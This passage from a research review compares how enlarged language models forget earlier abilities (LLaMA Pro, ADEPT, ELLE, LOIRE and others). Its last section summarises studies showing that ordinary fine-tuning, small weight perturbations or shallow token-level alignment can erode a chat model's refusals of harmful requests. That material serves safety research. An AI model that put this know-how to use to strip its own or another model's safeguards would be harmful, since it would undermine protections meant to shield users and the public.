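| SCALE-Adapt | 0.001 | 46.15 | 55.09 |
| SCALE-Route | 0.001 | 46.49 | 55.50 |

SCALE-Route's average English score fell by less than a point, while full training lowered it by more than four. About half of the loss from full training came from MMLU, where the score fell from 36.8% to 26.0%, barely better than guessing. The LoRA model and the model with frozen lower layers did no better on MMLU, but LLaMA Pro scored 34.4% and SCALE-Route 36.3%.

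Full training and LoRA practically tied for the best Korean test scores, gaining about six points each. SCALE-Route gained a little over four, and SCALE-Preserve, which protects the old entries most strictly, gained only two. In perplexity on Korean text, however, all the methods except SCALE-Preserve ended almost level. It is hard to tell how much the gap in test scores matters, because there were only three Korean tests and every model stayed close to 50% on one of them.

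The methods' learning rates differ by up to a factor of 100. Lee and colleagues chose them so that the methods would learn Korean about equally well, then compared how much English each lost. This is more informative than using the same rate for every method, since methods that train few parameters often need a higher one. But they report only one rate per method, so readers can't tell whether full training at half the rate would have kept much more English while learning only slightly less Korean.

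A second test repeated Zheng and colleagues' experiment on invented biographies, using Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. The model first learned to answer questions about 50,000 people. It was then enlarged and trained on questions about 20,000 new people. With both full training and LLaMA Pro, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 15% within 200 steps. With SCALE-Route, it stayed at 100% for the first 4,000 steps and ended at 36.9%.

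SCALE-Route's accuracy on the old questions fell gradually as its accuracy on the new ones rose, so it may have kept a perfect score for so long partly because it learned slowly. Its final score on the old questions is also lower than Zheng and colleagues got from fixed-size models (44% with freezing and 77% with replay), though the two experiments measured accuracy differently and stopped at different points.

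Lee and colleagues trained both SCALE-Route and LLaMA Pro at ten times the learning rate of the original experiment, because otherwise the few trainable parameters would not have learned the new answers well enough. The higher rate might have made LLaMA Pro forget faster, although SCALE-Route showed no sudden drop at the same rate.

### Choosing where to add layers

LLaMA Pro spaces its new layers evenly. ADEPT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead copies the layers that matter least for general text. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, it copied four of the last six layers.

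ADEPT then trains only the copies, which make up about 15% of the parameters. It recalculates the learning rate for each part of a copy every 500 steps, as that part's importance changes.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on roughly 15 billion tokens of either mathematics or medicine, three times over. Some of their medical results are below. MMLU measures what the model retained, while MedQA and CMB are medical exams in English and Chinese, respectively. For the Llama model, which started with poor Chinese, LLaMA Pro and ADEPT added eight layers instead of four.

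| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | Qwen3-1.7B, MedQA | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, CMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.6 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 35.6 |
| Full training | 59.4 | 48.5 | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| Full training with replay | 60.5 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| LoRA | 57.3 | 47.3 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA Pro | 59.8 | 50.4 | 64.2 | 47.1 |
| ADEPT | 62.8 | 50.8 | 65.2 | 61.8 |

The Llama model forgot little when trained with LoRA or LLaMA Pro, but it learned less than half as much Chinese medicine as it did with full training. With ADEPT, it learned as much as with full training and kept almost all of its MMLU score. In mathematics, ADEPT raised Qwen3-1.7B's GSM8K score from 57.6 to 70.5 and left the model's MMLU score unchanged, while full training lowered both scores.

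The learning rate may have put LLaMA Pro at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used a base rate of 0.00003 for every method, about a seventh of the rate that LLaMA Pro's developers chose. Their ablation, in which they removed one part of ADEPT at a time, suggests that the learning rate mattered. In the Llama model, choosing the layers by importance raised the CMB score only from 47.1 to 50.7, while adjusting the learning rates within the copies raised it to 61.8. ADEPT can double the base rate for the less important parts, so some of its advantage may come from training them at a higher rate.

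ADEPT's retention scores also call for some caution, because the method uses practice questions from MMLU and its Chinese counterpart to choose the layers and set the learning rates, and Zhang and colleagues measure retention on the main questions from the same two tests. But they also tried educational web text in place of the practice questions and found little difference for the Qwen models.

Placing the new layers late may matter more than the exact method used to place them. After medical training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.1 on MMLU with evenly spaced new layers, 61.6 with new layers spaced over the last part of the network, and 62.8 with new layers placed by importance. With even spacing, the lowest new layer follows the seventh old one, so only seven old layers are sure to compute the same values as before, compared with 23 under ADEPT's placement.

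*LLAMA PRO* shows that placing new layers late isn't always better. In its legal experiment, putting them all at the top preserved general ability no better than spacing them evenly, and the model learned much less law.

### Why the results for LLaMA Pro differ

LLaMA Pro seems to prevent forgetting in its developers' experiments but not in SCALE's. Neither the learning rate nor the length of training can explain this difference for the Korean experiment. Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA Pro at the same learning rate as its developers, 0.0002, and also used about 4.2 million tokens per step. They trained on fewer tokens in total, 60 billion compared with the original 80 billion.

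The training data is a better explanation, because the original mix of code and mathematics included a lot of English, while the Korean data contained as little as possible. When LLaMA Pro's developers trained on legal documents, a narrower kind of text, their model also lost five points on MMLU, even though the documents were in English. The model in the Korean experiment lost only 2.3 points. The two losses are not directly comparable, since Lee and colleagues started from a weaker model and MMLU scores near 25% have less room to fall, but their result hardly contradicts the original one.

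The base models and the tests differed too. Llama-3.2-1B is much smaller than LLaMA2-7B and may have had less spare capacity, which Marek and colleagues connect with forgetting. LLaMA Pro's developers also gave the model worked examples before most test questions, as many as 25 for ARC. Lee and colleagues gave none. Examples can remind a model what kind of answer to give, so tests with them may miss some of the forgetting that appears without them. (They don't always help. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, they lowered a fine-tuned model's score.)

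The biography results conflict most sharply with the others, but they come from a very different kind of test. The old and new questions have the same form and differ mainly in the person's name, so new layers that learn to give new answers can easily change the old answers as well. Code and school science questions have much less in common, so a new layer can learn to write Python without responding in the same way to a question about planets.

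In the biography experiment, training also can't have erased the old facts from LLaMA Pro's original weights, because those weights were frozen. Deleting the four new layers would bring the old answers back. The new layers must therefore have caused the drop to 15% by changing how the model used those facts, much like the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found in fixed-size models. The drop was just as fast, occurring within the first 200 steps.

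Lee and colleagues saw something similar inside the Korean model. All 16 old layers were frozen throughout training. The output of the last layer stayed close to the original at first, then abruptly changed direction at around step 1,000 and did not readily recover.

### Growth, freezing or learning less

A model could forget less because it learned less. This probably explains some of the results, such as LoRA's good retention after training on law, or LLaMA Pro's after training Llama 3 8B on medicine. But it can't explain them all. In the Korean experiment, the model with frozen lower layers learned less than LLaMA Pro and forgot more. LLaMA Pro and SCALE-Route gained similar amounts in Korean (4.7 and 4.4 points), but LLaMA Pro lost 2.6 points in English and SCALE-Route lost 0.7.

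The strongest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who varied how many layers they added to Llama 3 8B. After training, the model scored 40.5 on the Chinese medical exam with one new layer and 65.3 with 16. With more layers, it learned far more without forgetting noticeably more, at least as measured by MMLU, where its score went from 65.3 to 65.1.

Freezing the old weights doesn't explain the retention by itself either. LoRA freezes all of them, but in the Korean experiment it caused as much forgetting of English as full training did. The clearest failure is in the legal experiment, where LLaMA Pro put all eight new layers below the old ones. The enlarged model initially gave the same outputs as the base model, and its old weights stayed frozen, but after training its general scores were close to chance. It also learned almost nothing about unfair contract terms, so the training may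 have gone wrong, but freezing the old weights did not prevent the damage.

Adila and colleagues' own method widens the MLPs by copying existing neurons. They also tried freezing the old weights and adding new layers that started at zero, but the model's WinoGrande score fell sharply as they added more layers. When they trained the old weights as well, the model did much worse on the new task than with their own method. Copying neurons evidently worked better than adding layers from zero in their setting, which used a very high learning rate. LLaMA Pro's layers also start with zero output and did much better at a fifth of that rate, so starting at zero isn't necessarily the problem.

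These results suggest that retention depends mostly on how much the new parameters can disturb the old computation. Freezing removes one source of disturbance, and placing new layers late or separating new entries from old ones reduces another. Extra capacity seems to help mainly with learning. In the legal experiment, going from one new layer to eight raised the contract score from 67.5 to 75.1, while average general ability rose by less than a point. Adding 16 or 32 layers brought no further benefit.

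The best way to isolate the effect of growth would be to train the same layers with and without copying them first. Zhang and colleagues report such a comparison, but their Qwen3-1.7B results without copies match their LoRA results to the last digit, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake. For Llama 3 8B, training the chosen layers directly gave an MMLU score of about 58, against 65.2 with copies. The difference favours growth, but training every layer scored 59.2, slightly better than training only the chosen ones. That is surprising because training fewer of the old weights would normally do less damage.

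Their study is also the only one of the four that includes replay. They mixed 1.9 billion tokens of general web text into the training data, and this recovered only about one of the three points that Qwen3-1.7B had lost on MMLU. But they used ordinary next-word training on the web text rather than the KL penalty that worked much better for Marek and colleagues. None of the four studies compared growth with that penalty.

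## Experiments that follow an enlarged model through several domains or tasks

The experiments in the previous section stopped after one new subject. Developers usually train a model on several subjects in turn, and later training can destroy what the added parameters learned from the first. Lok tested this by training the same added layers on books and then on code. Two other groups enlarged their models again before each new domain and relied on replay to preserve what the models had learned from earlier domains.

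### Training the same new layers twice

Lok's base model had 12 layers and 253 million parameters, and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lok added 36 layers with gates at zero, bringing the model to 857 million parameters. Lok then froze all the old weights and trained the new layers on a collection of books, then trained the same layers on computer code. Each new domain had about 118 million tokens, as many as the Wikipedia text, and Lok trained for ten epochs on each.

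In a separate experiment, Lok trained the whole enlarged model on new text with some replay. The table shows perplexities from three runs of each experiment.

| Training | Perplexity on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layers only, on books | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92–93 |
| The same new layers, on code | Books | 28 | 437–481 |
| All weights, with replay | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 125–128 |

(The rise to 481 mentioned at the start of this report comes from the worst of the three runs.)

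After training on books, the model assigned the correct token in Wikipedia articles just over a quarter of the probability it had assigned earlier, on geometric average. The 12 old layers still computed exactly what they had before, so the drop came from the 36 layers above them.

The loss on books was far worse, probably because code resembles a novel less than a novel resembles an encyclopaedia, and because the model had learned the books only in its new layers, which Lok went on to train. Deleting those layers would return the Wikipedia perplexity to 25.9, but it would not restore performance on the books, because the frozen layers had never learned them.

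A developer who taught refusals to the new layers and then trained those layers on code would run the same risk. Freezing the base model would not protect the refusals.

Replay normally reduces forgetting, but Lok used this experiment as a deliberate case of destroying the old function, through what the paper calls replay onto a conflicting objective. The paper doesn't give the proportion of old text or explain the conflict. Unlike the other two experiments, this one also trained the old weights and used a distillation term, a gate warm-up and noise. It is therefore weak evidence about whether replay or freezing works better.

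### Capacity remained and the function was lost

In every run, growth had added 36 independent directions, one for each gate, and all of them were still there at the end. However, a direction can still be counted after its effect has changed. For example, raising a certain gate might at first make "whispered" more likely in a passage from a novel, and after training on code make a closing bracket more likely in a program. The gate would still count as one direction, even though it no longer helped with novels.

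Lok measured the angles between the 36 directions found after training on the books and the 36 found after training on the code. An angle of 0° means that the sets share a direction, and 90° means that a direction in one set has nothing in common with the other set. The median was about 86°, and random sets gave only angles between 85° and 90°. The two sets were therefore almost unrelated, although about five of the 36 angles were below 80° and one was below 60°.

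Lok concludes that a shortage of capacity did not cause this forgetting. That is right if capacity means the number of ways a model can adjust its outputs, as it does in the paper, because the enlarged model had as many as before and still forgot the books. But this kind of capacity is different from storage. A model with no room left for new facts, like the saturated model that Marek and colleagues trained, could still adjust its outputs in just as many ways.

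The angles are harder to interpret because Lok doesn't report how far the directions would have turned if the model had trained for longer on books. It is therefore unclear how much of the turn the change of subject caused. The comparison also used a stand-in for the model after its training on books. The stand-in came from a slightly different run and had a perplexity of 29.2 instead of 28.3.

Lok repeated the rank measurement with new layers whose output weights started at zero, and these also ended with 36 directions. The paper gives no perplexities on the old domains for this version, so the evidence of forgetting comes only from layers with gates.

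The most important omission is a 253-million-parameter model trained on the same books and code but not enlarged. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether growth reduced or increased forgetting. All the runs also started from one small base model. Lok did not test width growth and tried few ways of protecting the old function, omitting penalties on changes to important weights and other amounts of replay.

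A larger base model might have lost less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined versions of Qwen2.5 that their developers had continued pretraining on code or mathematics, and found only low to moderate forgetting. Larger models forgot less, and the mathematics models forgot more than the code models.

Perplexity also can't show how the model fails. *TFGN* (2026) reports tests of ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA on models with roughly 400 million to 9 billion parameters. When given the beginning of a prose passage, models switched to Python partway through after training on Python, and to Chinese characters after training on Chinese. A model that does this will have very high perplexity on prose, but it may still retain much of its ability to write it. Lok's model could have had the same problem after training on code. Training it briefly on half the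 books and testing it on the other half would help to find out, as this method did for Zheng and colleagues' invented biographies.

### A stacked model fine-tuned on three tasks

Süalp and Rezaei also followed an enlarged model through a sequence of tasks, but they started long after the enlargement. They compared the two 7-billion-parameter models described earlier, one of which had begun as a shallower model. Both learned to simplify text, reply with empathy and write questions, in that order. The table shows average scores after each task, in percent, and the forgetting score FG, which averages the proportional loss over all three stages.

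| Measure | Model | Before | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ordinary | 37.1 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 31.4 | 11.9 |
| Reading | Stacked | 36.7 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 6.8 |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 48.6 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning | Stacked | 50.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 7.3 |
| Stereotypes | Ordinary | 63.4 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 11.0 |
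| Stereotypes | Stacked | 60.7 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 61.3 | −0.9 |

The stacked model's advantage looks less solid stage by stage. After the second task, the two models had the same reading score. In reasoning, the stacked model has the lower FG, but it finished 5.2 points below its starting score, while the ordinary model finished 4.5 points below. (The table leaves out the knowledge scores, which were near chance throughout.)

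The stereotype measure comes from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50% is ideal. Fine-tuning brought the ordinary model's score closer to 50%, with nearly all of the change occurring during the first task, and left the stacked model's score at around 61%.

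If stacking makes a model retain what it has learned, the model would plausibly retain its biases too, and a developer might find it harder to remove a bad habit later. But a model can also approach 50% by becoming worse at judging which sentences are probable, since random preferences would give a perfect score. The ordinary model's reading and reasoning scores fell most sharply during the same first task, so some of its apparent improvement might be damage. With only one model of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

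Süalp and Rezaei acknowledge that both models overfitted on the first two tasks, where the loss on held-out examples rose while the training loss fell. They still used the final checkpoints, to keep their results comparable with those of Luo and colleagues. A gentler training schedule might have caused less forgetting in both models.

These results don't measure what survived the enlargement itself, because Süalp and Rezaei took their "before" scores after the long training that followed stacking. If the model lost something the small model had learned, either during stacking or in that training, the "before" scores would already reflect the loss and FG would be unaffected.

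### ELLE and growth before each new domain

An older line of work alternates between enlarging a model and training it on new data. In *ELLE*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on five domains in turn: Wikipedia and books, news, Amazon reviews, biomedical papers, and computer science papers. They enlarged it before each of the last four, so a BERT model (which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides) grew from 30 million to 125 million parameters.

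Qin and colleagues enlarged the model each time by copying neurons and dividing up their weights, adding a little noise, and inserting copies of some layers next to the originals. Because the inserted layers immediately change the model's outputs, they first trained the enlarged model for 5,000 steps on stored text from earlier domains. They then trained it for 20,000 steps on a mixture of nine parts new-domain text to one part old text. They did not freeze any weights. They also trained a vector for each domain, called a "prompt", and placed it before every text from that domain to indicate the kind of text that followed.

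They measured forgetting by the average rise in perplexity on earlier domains:

$$\mathrm{AP}^+ = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\left(\mathrm{PPL}_i^{\text{now}} - \mathrm{PPL}_i^{\text{then}}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the number of domains so far, and $\mathrm{PPL}_i^{\text{then}}$ is the model's perplexity on domain $i$ just after it finished training on that domain. These are the results after all five domains, with equal training time for each method:

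| BERT model | Average perplexity, all domains | Average rise, earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, new text only | 9.93 | 9.81 |
| Fixed size, replay | 6.39 | 3.16 |
| Fixed size, distillation on old text | 6.92 | 1.92 |
| Growth and replay | 4.22 | 0.65 |
| Growth, replay and recovery training | 4.13 | 0.52 |
| Full ELLE method | 4.06 | 0.44 |
| Frozen networks with new branches | 4.76 | 0.00 |

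Replay removed about two thirds of the rise. Growth itself also seems to have helped substantially, since adding it cut the remaining rise from 3.16 to 0.65, while recovery training, noise and prompts together cut it by only another 0.2.

But the fixed-size model stayed at 30 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of growing from the effect of being larger. Qin and colleagues also ran a series that started at 125 million parameters. In that series, a fixed-size model with replay had a final rise of 1.28 and an average perplexity of 3.82. It had about three times as much training time as the models in the table, so the comparison is rough. Still, this larger model got much of the benefit without growing, and its final predictions were better overall than those of the model that grew to the same size.

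The average rise in perplexity also favours models that grow during training. Suppose a small model has a perplexity of 39 on Wikipedia and a large one has 22. Both are then trained on several more domains, the small one grows along the way, and both end at 29 on Wikipedia. They now predict Wikipedia equally well, but the average rise is −10 for the grown model and 7 for the large one. The grown model may have forgotten just as much and made up for it by getting better at prediction in general.

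That is fine for a developer who wants low perplexity, but less reassuring for one who wants to keep a specific behaviour, because general improvement might not replace it if it is lost. Qin and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model gave to hidden words with those its predecessors gave. The similarity generally declined as the models learned more domains, and a fixed-size model trained by distillation stayed closer to its predecessors than the grown one did. They point to pictures of attention patterns that look much the same before and after growth, but models with similar attention patterns can produce different outputs.

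More growth didn't always help. In a shorter test with two hours of training per domain, the average rise was 2.80 with no growth, 1.11 with two layers and two attention heads added each time, and 1.49 with six of each. Larger models take longer per step, so they completed fewer steps in the two hours.

The method in the last row of the table is the only one that forgot nothing. It freezes the whole network after each domain and adds a new branch for the next, so text from an old domain can go through the old network alone. This works only if something outside the model identifies the domain, as with the adapters that Tonmoy and colleagues run only on audio.

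### LOIRE and the effect of distillation

*LOIRE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same five kinds of text but tried to preserve the model's outputs exactly at each enlargement. Before each new domain, the researchers enlarged one dimension of the model: first the residual stream, then the MLPs, then the number of attention heads, and finally the number of layers. Their main model, a GPT-style next-word predictor, grew from 28 million to 105 million parameters.

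The first three steps use Gesmundo and Maile's constructions. For depth, Han and colleagues insert a copy of each layer after the original and mix its output with its input:

$$h \mapsto \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Layer}(h)$$

The copy has no effect when $\lambda = 1$. A fixed schedule then lowers $\lambda$ to 0 over 5,000 steps, after which the copy works like any other layer. If $h = 3$ and the layer would output 5, the result is 3 at the start, 4 when $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, and 5 at the end. Lok's gates changed only through training, but this schedule removes the initial protection regardless of the data.

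The outputs were not exactly the same after growth, either. In a BERT-style version, perplexity rose from 6.72 to 7.48 when the residual stream was widened, and changed by 0.09 to 0.22 at the later steps. Han and colleagues do not explain these deviations. LayerNorm probably caused the one at the widening step. Adding zeros to a vector changes the normalised values of its old entries, as in the earlier example of (3, 4), and Han and colleagues overlook this in their proof.

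After each enlargement, the model trains on stored old text with a distillation loss. All its saved predecessors act as teachers, and the loss penalises the grown model for departing from their predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{next word}} + \sum_{j<t}\beta_j\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}_j \,\|\, \text{grown model})$$

The weight $\beta_j$ is 0.1 and becomes zero after 1,000 steps. Comparing versions with and without this loss gives an estimate of the effect of growth alone. All the models below finished with 105 million parameters.

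| GPT model | Average perplexity, all domains | Average rise, earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, new text only | 36.01 | 48.88 |
| Fixed size, replay | 20.66 | 8.58 |
| Growth and replay | 22.85 | 5.35 |
| Growth, replay, one teacher | 22.19 | 4.86 |
| Full LOIRE method | 19.19 | −3.84 |

Replay reduced the rise by far the most, by about 40 points in a model that never grew. Growing the model reduced it by another three points, but the grown model predicted text slightly worse on average than the fixed-size one. It may also have used less computation, since the full method used about 29% less than the fixed-size model with replay. Distillation from all the earlier models reduced the rise by nine more points, and with this addition the grown model outperformed the fixed-size one on both measures.

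The negative figure doesn't mean that nothing was forgotten. These are the full method's perplexities on each domain as training proceeded:

| After training on | Wikipedia and books | News | Reviews | Biomedical | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and books | 38.69 | | | | |
| News | 33.37 | 30.16 | | | |
| Reviews | 32.03 | 31.45 | 24.67 | | |
| Biomedical papers | 33.01 | 30.55 | 27.13 | 13.45 | |
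| Computer science papers | 28.71 | 27.60 | 24.27 | 11.03 | 12.28 |

About two thirds of the average improvement comes from the first domain, where the enlarged model's perplexity fell from 38.69, when it had 28 million parameters, to 28.71 at the end. But the fixed-size model had reached 22.43 on that domain before it learned any others. The enlarged model also forgot some of what it had learned, as its perplexity on reviews rose from 24.67 to 27.13 when it was trained on biomedical papers. The enlargement before that training had changed the number of attention heads without adding parameters. Perplexity on all the old domains then fell after the last enlargement, which doubled the number of layers.

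Results for a bigger model were mixed. Han and colleagues grew one from 177 million to 1.1 billion parameters and compared it with a model that had 1.1 billion throughout. The average rise was larger for the grown model after three domains (32.6 versus 21.5) but smaller after five (3.5 versus 19.5), so stopping after the third domain would have reversed the conclusion about growth.

They also tested whether how layers are added matters. When they put the copied layers on top of the old stack at the last step, the average rise was 157, compared with −3.84 when they phased the copies in beside the originals. So a poor start can be harmful, at least when later training is short and mostly on something new. Yet after fine-tuning on ten separate tasks, the stacked version came close to the other on most of them and did better on one, so stacking can't have erased most of what the model had learned.

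### Why the single-step results look better

Single-step studies such as *LLAMA PRO* measure abilities that the base model had before it was enlarged, and they keep the weights behind those abilities frozen. They don't test whether the new layers retain what they have learned when the model is then trained on a second subject. The loss on books in Lok's experiment therefore doesn't contradict them.

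The loss on Wikipedia is harder to reconcile with them, because it also came from one round of training with the old weights frozen. But Lok's new layers made up three quarters of the enlarged model's depth and about 70% of its parameters. Everything the old layers computed had to pass through all 36 new layers, and small changes in each can add up to a very different output. LLaMA Pro's eight new layers made up only a fifth of its depth, and its developers spread them among the old ones.

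The training text probably contributed as well. LLaMA Pro's varied mixture replayed some of its earlier training, while Lok's model was trained only on books, in ten passes.

Perplexity changes whenever the probability of the right token changes, while a multiple-choice score changes only when the model picks a different answer, so the same drift can look worse in perplexity. But the choice of test explains less of the difference in results than one might expect, because LLaMA Pro's perplexity on stories hardly rose either.

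A developer could extend the single-step approach to several subjects by adding new layers for each one and freezing them after training on it. The model would grow with every subject, and text on earlier subjects would still pass through the newest layers unless something routed it around them.

ELLE and LOIRE avoid that by training all the weights and rehearsing the old domains. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, reports that such replay is still common in continued pretraining and often effective. Qin and colleagues needed little stored text. With 34 million tokens per domain, 1% of the original, the average rise was 0.70 instead of 0.44. However, the ELLE and LOIRE experiments measured forgetting only on the rehearsed domains. A behaviour that never appeared in the stored text could have disappeared without affecting any of these figures.

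## Whether safety training survives further fine-tuning

ELLE and LOIRE measured forgetting by how well a model predicted text, which reveals little about whether the model refuses harmful requests. Researchers have studied refusals mostly in models that stay the same size, and those experiments provide a baseline for comparison with models that are enlarged.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

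Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. Guo and colleagues later used the same set. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that got a 5.

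| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (everyday instructions) | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

All three are ordinary datasets that developers use to make models more helpful, and each model trained on them only once. For Llama, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per weight update). They also showed that deliberately training a model on harmful examples can remove its refusals much more thoroughly.

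After every kind of harmless training, both models complied more often with harmful requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others. Perhaps the original safety training had covered those subjects less well.

The amount of new training doesn't explain how much of its safety training a model loses. One pass through Alpaca, about 400 updates at this batch size, left Llama 2 giving harmful answers to 16.1% of the requests. Guo and colleagues' Llama 3.1 model lost far more in 25 updates, though the models and settings differed.

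Qi and colleagues suggested that the models had either forgotten their safety training or learned from the helpful examples to comply with every request. Researchers have since proposed other explanations.

### The first few words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96% of the harmful requests they tested with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training changes little beyond those opening words. To test this, they compared the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model it came from gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. The two models differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

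The opening words of an answer can be enough to make a model answer safely, even if it has had no safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. This supports the earlier doubt about what the apology in Guo and colleagues' experiment showed.

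If refusals depend on the first few words, a small change in the weights could turn a refusal into an answer. In the earlier example, "Sorry" has a logit of 3 and "Sure" has 2. Training on thousands of examples that answer directly might raise "Sure" to 3.1. "Sure" would then be the most likely first word, and the model would probably go on to answer, even though its predictions for later words had hardly changed.

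If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should weaken refusals mainly by changing the start of an answer, and limiting those changes should preserve them. In the 2024 experiments, the opening tokens did change most, and penalising changes to their probabilities made refusals last longer. However, the step-by-step measurements came from training on harmful examples, whose answers contradict a refusal from the first word, so they are less direct evidence about training on harmless data.

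This shallowness is avoidable. Safety examples rarely show an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, so the model never learns to recover. When Qi and colleagues added such examples, the effect of safety training extended further into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead presents a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to respond. Its differences from an unaligned model are spread over the whole assessment.

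### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that a model behaves a little like a stretched spring. Alignment pulls it away from its pretraining behaviour, and further training lets it return. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind this. If training compresses data into the weights, the pretraining text should have much more influence than the alignment data because there is so much more of it. The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that more deeply aligned models revert faster.

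Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive stages of alignment, then compared how easily training could move it forward a stage or back a stage. In every model and dataset they tried, training it back gave a lower loss than training it forward. But the model had already been in the earlier state, and networks tend to relearn things quickly, so ordinary relearning could produce the same result without any special tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

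In another experiment, models with more aligned training data performed better at first but deteriorated faster when then trained on the opposite kind of data. This fits the prediction, although a model that scores higher at first also has more to lose. The results from Guo and colleagues suggest the opposite. Of their two copies, the one with more safety training kept more of its refusals, at least by the end of the harmless fine-tuning.

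The effect of further training on safety also depends on which harmless data is used. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 15,000 examples from either Dolly or ORCA, a collection that includes harder reasoning problems. After training on Dolly, the model gave unsafe answers to 16% of harmful requests. After training on ORCA, it gave none, and even with 50,000 ORCA examples the rate was only 0.19%. This is another difficulty for the idea that any further training undoes safety training.

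Supporters of the theory could reply that ORCA happened to reinforce the alignment. GPT-4 wrote explanations of the kind ORCA contains, so some of GPT-4's caution may have passed into the dataset. Kim and colleagues found ORCA slightly more similar to a set of safety data than the other datasets were, but the similarity was so low that they doubt it explains the result. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* suggests that reversion comes mainly from examples whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would predict. That could help explain why datasets differ in their effects. But such examples also cause the largest weight changes, so nearly any theory would predict that they do the most damage.

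### A narrow region of safe weights

The direction of further training may matter less than how far it moves the weights. In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", a region around a model's original weights in which the model keeps refusing and outside which safety drops sharply. If this is right, even random changes will remove refusals when they are large enough, and training that moves the weights only slightly will preserve them.

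Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 eliminated the model's safety while its score for following instructions was still declining slowly. Random noise neither teaches a model to comply nor resembles pretraining text, so neither can explain this loss of safety. Kim and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more unsafe answers the further their weights had moved.

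Refusals may still differ less from other trained behaviour than they appear to here. A small change in one logit can turn a refusal into compliance, whereas a score for following instructions averages graded answers and so declines gradually. The same amount of internal damage could therefore cause a sudden drop in refusals but only a gradual decline in the instruction-following score.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. They subtract a pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and call the difference the alignment direction. They then measure how far they can move the weights before the model becomes unsafe. For Llama 2, the limit was 0.129 along the alignment direction and 0.0099 along the direction in which training on harmful examples had moved them. For Gemma 2, the first limit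 was almost seventy times the second. It is to be expected that a model becomes harmful fastest when its weights move the way harmful training moved them, and these measurements don't show which way harmless training moves them.

### Better training settings

If gentle training keeps a model inside a safe region, much of the reported damage should be avoidable. Kim and colleagues tried lower learning rates, larger batches and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before each update. They trained the slower runs for longer. They also tested weight averaging, which uses a running average of the model's weights instead of the latest ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 520 harmful requests.

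| Model and data | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Phi-3, Dolly | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 |

Better settings alone prevented between 56% and 79% of the unsafe answers. For Llama 2 trained on Dolly, they also raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. For Alpaca the score fell from 5.0 to 4.7.

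The training recipe matters a great deal, but Kim and colleagues haven't shown that a poor recipe caused the original 2023 result. Their default batches had eight examples on each of two processors, while Qi and colleagues used batches of 128 with the same learning rate. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that smaller batches and higher learning rates generally did more damage, and their figure of 16.1% for Alpaca came from the gentler, recommended settings. The match with Kim and colleagues' 16% is a coincidence, since the two teams used different requests and judged the answers differently.

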